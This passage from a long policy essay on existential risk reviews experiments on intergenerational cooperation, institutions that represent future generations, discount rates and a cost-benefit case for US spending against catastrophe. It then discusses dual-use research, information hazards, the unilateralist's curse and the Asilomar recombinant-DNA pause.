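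| Generation reached | Without punishment (17 sequences) | With punishment (18 sequences) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 29% | 56% |
| Third | 12% | 28% |
| Fourth | 0% | 17% |

Punishment changed individual behaviour only slightly. The share of players who paid at least €5 rose from 68% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.113). But that rise increases the probability that three such players end up together from 31% to 49%, and the advantage compounds with each generation. More later generations received money with punishment, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018), although that test counts groups that never got to play as separate failures. Among groups that did play, about 55% passed the game on with punishment and 29% without, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.057).

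More than 90% of those asked why they had punished someone gave reasons related to fairness to later groups. People will evidently spend money to defend strangers who cannot defend themselves. But they mostly punished after the group had already failed, and the cost of punishment offset the gains, so average earnings were not significantly higher with punishment than without it.

Uncertainty about a threshold undermines cooperation, as the previous section described, but voting may protect against this. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023), some players were told that the pool would refill if they took no more than 40 units, and others only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. With voting, groups left enough for the pool to refill 87.5% of the time when they knew the limit and 84.6% when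 they did not. Without voting, the figures were 16.7% and 23.1%.

This is encouraging, but the true limit was 40 in every game. A group that took exactly 40 without knowing the limit counted as a success, although it would have destroyed the pool if the limit had been 35. The experiment was also small, with ten pools in each version. It may provide more reliable evidence about how voting works. When Balmford and colleagues simulated new groups from the choices of players who knew the limit but had no vote, 19% of the groups left enough. Applying the median rule to the same choices afterwards raised this to 33%. When they used the choices of players who knew they were voting, the figure was 90%, so most of the improvement came from people behaving differently.

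Real democracies rarely work by median vote. Citizens elect representatives, and Balmford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Milinski and others in which elected representatives made cooperation worse.

Another way to encourage restraint is to give players a stake in the future. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) told half of their 430 students in Singapore that they had a 50% chance of inheriting their own pool. In a single-round game, 46% of these players took a fair share or less, compared with 36% of the others. That was still far too few, because all five members of a group would show such restraint only about 2% of the time. All but one of the 86 groups took too much. When the game lasted five rounds and players could watch the pool shrink, only about 8% held back.

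Generations in these games don't overlap as parents and children do. All the benefits also go to later groups, whereas preventing extinction saves people alive today too. Both simplifications probably make cooperation look harder than it is. However, players know exactly how their choice will affect the next group, which makes cooperation easier.

### Appointing someone to speak for the future

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested giving later generations a representative. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable one that was better for the groups after them. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for future generations. Those groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest, according to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for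 carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Japanese towns have since used the idea in planning workshops.

Later results are mixed. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) write in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* that a delegate did not help when researchers repeated the experiment with the general public in Bangladesh. Kuo and colleagues instead describe the Bangladeshi research as finding a significant effect in rural areas and little in cities. They also mention a study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

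Shahen and colleagues tested a method that needs no delegate. Players imagined belonging to the next generation, said what they wanted the current generation to do, and then decided from their real position. They chose the sustainable option in 44.5% of cases, compared with 33.7% for players who did not do the exercise. The raw difference may understate the effect, because a separate test had classed 33% of the players who did the exercise as generous, compared with 55% of the others. But only 97 players took part, each making 36 decisions, and the evidence is weaker when each player is treated as one observation (p = 0.072).

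Kuo and colleagues tested the approach on a more realistic policy choice in an online survey of 950 people in Taiwan. Half of them, chosen at random, first answered questions that asked them to imagine the lives of future generations. This made them 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax over a scheme without one. But respondents didn't have to pay the tax they chose, and the effect might disappear once people have to pay.

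### Benefits now, costs later

A government can also harm later generations by keeping something dangerous that is useful today. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls such things "front-loaded goods", and his main example is fossil fuels. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, applies the idea to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear-armed countries immediately gain status and, many people believe, a lower risk of conventional war, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. Each generation therefore has reason to leave the problem to the next, which Gardiner calls "intergenerational buck-passing".

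Suppose nuclear weapons give each generation 10 units of benefit. A nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm, 100 to the people alive at the time and 900 to later generations. If the risk of war is 0.1% a year, the chance of one during a 30-year generation is about 3%. The living then face an expected loss of 3 units, which is less than their benefit, so they keep the weapons even though the expected loss to everyone is 30. The next generation faces the same benefits and risks and makes the same decision, and this can continue until a war happens.

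At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of war within a generation is about 26%. The expected loss to the living is then 26, so they should give up the weapons for their own sake. On these numbers, the interests of the generations conflict only if the risk is below about 0.35% a year. Rendall acknowledges that his argument is strongest when the annual risk is low. He thinks the true figure is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, so it could be above or below that threshold.

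Public opinion does not fit the argument neatly. In two 2018 surveys, Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50%. People who believe this have a strong selfish reason to want change. Rendall replies that they do not expect the attack soon. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common reply was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. That sounds more like procrastination than calculating that somebody else will suffer. A vivid reminder of the danger might move procrastinators to act, but a generation that really does gain from waiting would still have no selfish reason to.

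Rendall also argues that nuclear war is almost inevitable in the long run if nothing changes. This is true if the annual risk stays constant, but the risk could fall. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of a war ever happening would be about 18%. The argument also assumes that giving up the weapons would reduce the danger, which supporters of deterrence dispute.

His proposals require relatively little sacrifice from people alive today. He suggests forms of deterrence that would not cause a nuclear winter, refuges in case deterrence fails, and research into how groups of countries stop preparing for war with each other. He expects progress to come more from political or technological innovation than from sacrifice, since three decades of climate negotiations produced so little of it.

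### Elections and the long term

Boyd and Wilson state that short election cycles can obstruct long-term planning, a claim many people make without offering evidence. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), in which the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level US presidential election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and only about $200 million a year on preparedness.

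Many of the voters who fund flood defences usually live to benefit from them. If voters do not reward even this, they are unlikely to reward protection for people born in 2200. But the study doesn't establish that voters are impatient. They may simply notice relief more, since it is often a cheque from the government, while a stronger culvert is easy to miss. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports a survey experiment on reforms to American state pensions, in which people were wary of delayed benefits mainly because they doubted the benefits would arrive. If doubt is the main obstacle, a government that can make its promises credible has more room to act than it would if voters did not care about later benefits.

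Some governments have imposed immediate costs for benefits decades away. Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) examines several such cases among pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In the late 1990s, for example, Canada agreed to raise pension contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% within a few years and invest the surplus. Jacobs argues that politicians impose such costs when they feel safe from electoral punishment, believe the policy will produce the long-term benefits, and can stop the groups that bear the costs from blocking it.

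Nuclear waste is a harder case than pensions. Finland has built a repository deep in the bedrock to isolate spent fuel for around 100,000 years, and power companies pay into a fund for it while their reactors are running. Almost everyone it protects is unborn. But the waste already existed, the companies could pass the cost on to their customers, and the law required them to pay. A government trying to prevent a purely hypothetical catastrophe has none of these advantages.

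Elections alone also don't explain why governments neglect later generations. In data on 128 countries, Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries had more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for income, inequality and corruption. This correlation cannot establish that democracy is the cause, but it doesn't support the idea that governments without elections take better care of the future.

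### Institutions that represent the future

Several governments have tried to give later generations a formal representative or at least a formal promise. Their powers differ greatly.

| Institution | What it can do, or could | Main limit | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | demand information from ministries and time to comment on bills | no veto, and no say on defence or foreign affairs | abolished |
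| Finland's Committee for the Future | answer the government's report on the future on behalf of parliament | does not normally handle bills | permanent committee |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | review public bodies and make recommendations | cannot overrule a decision | in operation |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations | record commitments by member states | not legally binding | first review due in 2028 |

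The Israeli parliament created its commission in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. His right to ask for time to prepare an opinion gave him significant power, because he could use it to hold up a bill near a deadline. Some members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later repealed the law that created the commission. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate and to intervene in environmental cases, but reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman's from 2012.

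Finland's committee has lasted since 1993, perhaps because it threatens nobody. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament who study long-term questions and debate the report on the future that each government submits. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) found that the committee had helped establish long-term thinking in parliament but had limited influence on legislation.

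Wales went further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A body that receives a recommendation from the future generations commissioner must publish a response and explain any refusal to follow it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Supporters often credit the law, but the first minister also said that the road cost too much. Reviews by the auditor general for Wales have found some better planning, but also uneven practice and less change than the law was meant to produce. The courts have been reluctant to enforce its general duties. Defence and most foreign policy are outside the Welsh government's control, so the commissioner has little to do with nuclear weapons or asteroids.

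The evaluations of all these bodies rely on interviews, documents and individual cases, so nobody can say with much confidence what Finland or Wales would have decided without them. There are also too few cases to prove that strong powers lead to abolition, although the Israeli and Hungarian cases suggest it. A parliament can dismiss a representative of future generations whenever the advice becomes inconvenient, whereas a delegate in an experiment keeps the role until the game ends.

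The UN declaration, which member states adopted in September 2024 alongside a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future, creates no representative for future generations. The secretary-general had proposed a special envoy, but the declaration only takes note of the idea. It asks governments to consider the long-term effects of their policies but provides no penalty if they don't. The General Assembly will review progress in 2028, so governments will be judging how well they kept their own promises.

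## What governments should pay to prevent catastrophe

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, to decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that this method justifies spending far more on catastrophic risk than the United States does now, even if officials count only people alive today. The result depends on how officials price a small reduction in the risk of death, how heavily they discount later benefits, and how much they think the spending would reduce catastrophic risk.

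### The price of a small risk

Analysts estimate what people will pay for slightly more safety, not what a particular person's life is worth. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

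US agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Neither source is ideal, since workers may misjudge the danger and survey respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state.

### What discounting does to later benefits

Analysts convert a benefit due in *t* years into its present value by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At 2% a year, a benefit of 100 due in a century is worth about 14 today, but at 7% it is worth about 0.1. The same benefit due in ten years is worth 82 today at 2% and 51 at 7%, so the choice of rate matters much less over that period.

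A policy that produces a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 50 today at a discount rate of 2% and about 14 at 7%. At the higher rate, nearly 97% of the value comes from the first 50 years. By choosing a high rate, a government can therefore give later generations almost no weight without debating whether it should.

The UK Treasury builds its rate from a formula:

r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is a preference for having benefits sooner, which the Treasury puts at 0.5%. The term μg reflects the expectation that later people will be richer and gain less from an extra pound. With growth (g) of 2% and μ equal to 1, it adds 2%. The last term, L, adds 1% for catastrophic risk, giving 3.5% in total. Only δ treats a person's wellbeing as less important simply because it comes later. Discounting at δ alone would leave a benefit due in a century with 61% of its value.

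The 1% for catastrophic risk in the Green Book discount rate is hard to apply to existential-risk policy. If all of it were the yearly chance of a disaster that destroyed a policy's benefits, those benefits would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. But the figure also covers individual deaths and obsolescence, in unspecified proportions, according to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury. An analyst who applied it to a measure against catastrophe would also be treating the danger as fixed, even though the measure is meant to reduce it.

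### The rates governments prescribe

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets discount rates for regulations in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB tells agencies to use both 3%, which reflects how people trade present consumption against future consumption, and 7%, which reflects the return on private investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced both with a default of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to the National Law Review. The draft had proposed 1.7%, based mostly on a 30-year average. The American Action Forum, a think tank, called the method defensible but doubted that the resulting rate would match the conditions businesses faced after two years of higher inflation.

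The revision lasted little more than a year. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the 3% and 7% rates again apply to regulations. OMB (2026) publishes separate rates every year for cost-effectiveness studies and leasing decisions.

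In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* still set the discount rate at 3.5% in February 2026, falling to 3% for benefits in years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommended starting at 3%, and using 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which bring their largest benefits when society is doing worst. An extra pound is worth more to people in a ruined economy, so benefits that arrive in one should be discounted at a lower rate.

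| Official or proposed schedule | Starting rate | Value today of 100 due in a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, 2003 Circular A-4 (in force) | 3% and 7% | 5.2 and 0.1 |
| US, 2023 Circular A-4 (revoked) | 2% | 14 or slightly more |
| UK, guidance of February 2026 | 3.5% | 5.1 |
| UK, Freeman and Groom, standard | 3% | 7.8 |
| UK, Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5% | 34 |

The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the main rate to 3% and publish the details with the Budget on 28 October, Parashuraman reported for Reuters. She did not mention the social insurance rate, which would matter far more for catastrophic risk. In early November, the Department for Transport's regularly updated *TAG data book* (2018) still listed the change as forthcoming for transport projects.

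### A calculation for the United States

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation has five steps:

1. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade.
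2. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way within a decade. The equivalent figure for road accidents is about 0.12%.
3. They assume that a package of preventive measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, this would save at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
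4. At $7 million each, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.
5. The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes.

About 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Counting only the benefit to them reduces the total to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

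Most of the inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of a life and the highest official discount rate, and assume that the government pays everything at the start but gets the benefit only at the end. They ignore smaller disasters and deaths abroad. The package would pass at any discount rate below about 12%.

The weak point in the argument is its assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that match what people know about this one, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but nobody has data that could confirm either figure.

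| Reduction in risk over the decade | Benefit at $7 million a life and 7% | Benefit at $11.8 million a life and 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $161 billion |

With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. With the more generous inputs, the threshold is about 1 in 4,000. Someone who thinks the reduction would be only 1 in 5,000 should reject the package under either set of inputs.

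The result is also close if we price a year of healthy life instead of a whole life, as health economists often do. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, the benefit would be half that, and the package would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and dates from the mid-1990s.

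### Doubts about the risk estimates

The benefit calculation needs only the reduction in risk, but the starting level of risk affects how plausible that reduction is. If the risk is Ord's 1.85% per decade, the package has to remove about a twentieth of it to achieve a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, or about 0.13% per decade, and the package would have to remove more than three-quarters of that. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by then at 9%, in which case removing a twelfth of the risk would be enough. An event that kills 5 billion people falls between the two in severity.

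Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their estimates for AI are the most speculative and that the next decade may be safer than later ones. Their nuclear figure assumes that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine, although some scientists doubt that the smoke would cool the planet that much. Shulman himself expects a milder famine than the study they cite predicts, but still expects billions of deaths.

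The pooled figures also don't show how much the measures differ. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which nearly $300 billion is for biological threats, including $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety gets $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. On the cautious inputs, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The biological measures would need to reduce the chance by much more to justify their cost, and a favourable total for the whole package doesn't show that they would.

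The most persuasive part of the case seems to be Shulman and Thornley's argument for those measures, which doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, only slightly more than the biological measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent about a fifth of them. Whether they could is still a judgement, but the starting risk is based on history.

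### Why not appeal to the future directly?

Longtermists, who give high priority to how the distant future goes, make a more ambitious argument. They expect far more people to live in the future than are alive now, think those lives will probably be good, and believe that more good lives make the world better. If they are right, human extinction would be an overwhelming loss even apart from the deaths it caused.

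Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, and officials value each at $7 million without discounting. Lowering the risk by one in a million would be worth $7 trillion, more than a fifth of what the US economy produces in a year. A longtermist who makes this calculation must first reject the official discount rates, which would remove nearly all of that value if the lives were centuries away.

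Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but do not think governments should base policy on this argument. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. A policy that took the argument at face value would ask more of the present generation than citizens would accept, so no democratic government could adopt and keep it.
2. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending than governments undertake.
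3. A policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" concludes that governments should fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, and that longtermists should campaign for no more than that.

The first premise is convincing when applied to the extreme policy they describe, which might involve large tax rises, cuts to pensions and medical care, and sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. It is less convincing when applied to a policy that goes slightly beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports. Public attitudes can also shift. In the 2019 study by Schubert and colleagues, considering the long-term consequences raised the share of participants who judged extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%, and assuming future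 life would be much better than today raised it to 77%. These participants did not have to pay for anything, so the study does not show how much they would sacrifice.

The third premise rests on diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points. Better detection that halves the second would also reduce it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 if research is already safer. Shulman and Thornley expect governments that use cost-benefit analysis to fund the best measures first, so the remaining measures would reduce the risk by less.

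A longtermist can accept this arithmetic and still object that, if trillions of lives depend on the last 0.25 points of risk reduction, those points may be worth more than everything else in the budget. On that view, a policy that reduces risk by almost as much can still be much worse. The better reason for longtermists to settle for cost-benefit analysis is that a government might actually adopt it.

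### Refuges as a test

Refuges are the clearest example of a protection that governments would underfund if they considered only the interests of people alive today. Suppose a refuge could keep 5,000 Americans alive through a catastrophe that would otherwise kill them. If the risk of that catastrophe is 1.85% per decade, the refuge would save about 93 lives per decade in expectation. At $7 million per life, that is worth about $65 million a year before discounting. A longtermist would value the refuge far more highly because the survivors might rebuild civilisation.

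Shulman and Thornley's solution is to count what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects, about 25 times what the value of the occupants' lives would justify in the example. In one precedent, the US Justice Department counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

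One objection is that people who care about others also care about what others have to pay, so the two concerns cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that later generations will not pay for the refuges. That is true if the government uses current taxes, but not if it borrows and leaves them the debt. The $5 figure is also only illustrative. If citizens were willing to pay only 10 cents, the budget would be $33 million a year, and longtermists committed to this policy would have to accept it.

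### Pricing lives when everyone may die

The value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals and makes little sense for large ones. Multiplying $11.8 million by 330 million Americans gives about $3,900 trillion, which is more than 100 times the country's yearly output and more than Americans could pay to save themselves. Shulman and Thornley's calculation avoids this problem because the package reduces each person's risk by only about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is small enough for the method to apply.

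A harder objection to answer is that adding up individual prices leaves out what is special about a catastrophe. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to survive if the worker dies. The method also values preventing 330,000 certain deaths the same as removing a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 330 million Americans die, though many people would think the second much more important. Freeman and Groom see a related limit to standard discounting. They advise the Treasury to analyse welfare effects directly for the largest projects, which might change the growth of the whole economy.

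These omissions mostly make prevention look less valuable than it is. Shulman and Thornley add that officials in both countries have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they suggest doing the same for deaths from nuclear winter. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore better at showing that a measure is worth buying than at setting the most a government should pay. But it can't show that a measure is worth buying unless officials have a credible estimate of how much it reduces the risk. Fat tails also make the choice of a maximum loss as contentious here as it is in climate economics.

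### If the living already have reason to pay

If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, the benefits to Americans alive today are enough to justify more US spending, so later generations' lack of a vote cannot be the whole reason the United States doesn't spend more. Free riding between countries doesn't fully explain it either, because the calculation leaves out all benefits to foreigners. Free riding better explains why small countries spend too little. With the same figures, a country of 5 million people would gain about $10 billion from the package and would never buy it alone.

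Officials may also doubt that the measures would work, in which case low spending might be reasonable. This explanation is plausible for AI but less so for pandemics. In 2022, after Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans, Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act. Voters' preference for relief over preparation and the tendency to neglect rare events may both have contributed. Shulman and Thornley add that people free ride within a country too, because anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Campaigners for road safety or cleaner air face the same problem, so it does not set existential risk apart.

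Concern for later generations is still needed to justify large-scale refuges, and in that case it does make existential-risk policy distinctive. For most of the package, the obstacle may be a more mundane gap in the requirements for cost-benefit analysis. Presidents since Reagan have required US agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that neglected them. But agencies must do this only when they propose a rule, so officials who propose nothing never have to calculate the cost of inaction.

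## Regulating a technology before its effects are known

Officials struggle to calculate the harm that inaction on a new technology would cause. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily influence how a technology develops early on, when few people depend on it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, whole industries rely on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

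Leaded petrol came into wide use before its harm to the public was proven. American companies began selling it in 1923, and refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. Some doctors warned that the exhaust would harm the public, but they could not prove it, and a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. By the time the proof came decades later, engines and refineries all over the world depended on lead. The United States did not finish phasing out leaded petrol for cars until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

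Collingridge advised governments to keep their mistakes cheap to correct, for example by favouring technologies that they could later change or replace.

### What existential stakes change

People survived the damage from leaded petrol and could ban it afterwards. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so waiting for evidence makes sense only if a warning is likely to come first. If a clear warning is four times as likely as the catastrophe at any given time, a government that waits for the warning will be too late in one case out of five.

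A technology can also become dangerous to abandon. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh give the example of solar geoengineering in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter. If the world relied on particles in the stratosphere for cooling and then stopped adding them, temperatures might rise suddenly and catastrophically. A government that discovered serious side effects might have no safe way to stop. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that geoengineering is unusual because the world can choose not to use it. With most other risky technologies, companies expect short-term profits, so development continues while governments wait.

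### Dual use

Research is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm. In 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that doesn't normally kill mice, and accidentally created a version that killed 60% of them, including mice immune to the original. By 2003 another team had raised the death rate to 100%, but Beckstead and Ord note that it had also found treatments that protected mice from the new virus. A regulator who stopped the second team's project would have prevented the deadlier virus but also lost the treatments.

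*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) proposes three questions to ask before an experiment that could do serious harm. Does the experiment address a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat? Have people with the right expertise weighed the benefits and risks? Can researchers minimise the risks? The first question is the most useful, because an experiment has a weak claim to be necessary if a safer method would do the same job.

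Informed people can still disagree about whether a technology's benefits justify its risks. In 2012, two teams published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help scientists develop vaccines and recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Opponents replied that laboratories sequence wild samples too slowly for the findings to help much, and that a mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the US government's biosecurity advisory board, found that informed people often could not agree because the issue was partly one of values.

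### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm if it spreads. Even a warning can create one. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make.

In late 2011 the US advisory board reviewed two papers on bird flu experiments and asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. After seeing revised versions, the board reversed its advice on both papers, though some members dissented on one, and the journals published them in full. The viruses already existed when the board first reviewed the papers, so it was deciding only who would learn how to make them.

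American policy still leaves much of the decision to publish risky research to scientists and editors. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) tells research institutions not to release information that would compromise national security, but only suggests that journals review risky papers more strictly.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a claimed danger, and it may lead other countries to suspect a weapons programme. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) concludes that secrecy about mirror life is both infeasible and destabilising, because the materials and skills are available worldwide. A reasonable compromise is to publish the reasons for concern and withhold laboratory instructions, which help an attacker far more than a general warning does. The two are not always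 easy to separate, since a convincing account of why something is feasible may contain part of the method.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When several parties can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and that party is the one most likely to have underestimated the danger. Suppose ten laboratories are considering a dangerous project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is

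1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

With 20 laboratories, the chance of a mistake is 88%. If ten laboratories instead agreed to go ahead only when a majority thought the project safe, the chance would be about 1 in 6,800.

These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would be wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote would not help. Letting any one laboratory veto the project can stop it even when it is safe. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, at least one will block it 65% of the time.

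In 2012, a company working with the American businessman Russ George dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada to feed plankton and, through them, salmon. Governments had agreed in 2008 to discourage ocean fertilisation except for small scientific studies. That was far too little iron to affect the climate, but the project showed that one company could fertilise the ocean without asking the other people affected.

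*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom suggests that to stop every dangerous actor and survive such a technology, humanity might need much more surveillance and a global authority able to act decisively, though he concedes that this system may not be desirable overall. Sundaram thinks this view overlooks how training, professional norms and funders already steer research.

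Her approach works well against the curse when the laboratories are careless or poorly informed. If sharing evidence cut each laboratory's chance of error from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one proceeds would fall from 65% to 18%. Her approach would do little to stop somebody who wanted to cause harm.

### Asilomar

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves began in the early 1970s, when biologists in California learned to join DNA from different sources and copy the resulting "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and cause cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

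In 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" some recombinant DNA experiments until they could meet to discuss them. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can know, everyone complied. The technique had harmed nobody. Berg later recalled that he and his colleagues had no data showing that the experiments were dangerous, but also none showing that they were safe.

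About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in February 1975, with a few lawyers and one bioethicist. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to develop safer host organisms. They also continued to defer some work, including experiments with DNA from dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its 1976 guidelines on these recommendations.

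The pause seems to have set research back only modestly. Berg accepted that it would delay, and might end, some worthwhile experiments, but most work resumed within a year or two. NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake. Even if he was right about the hazard, a short pause was a way to find out without losing much.

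Asilomar worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on the same funder, and researchers could test the hazard in small steps. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological warfare and gene therapy. Critics have asked whether the scientists were trying to avoid stricter regulation by outsiders. The omission of warfare looks serious in hindsight because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

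### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them, but nobody has made one.

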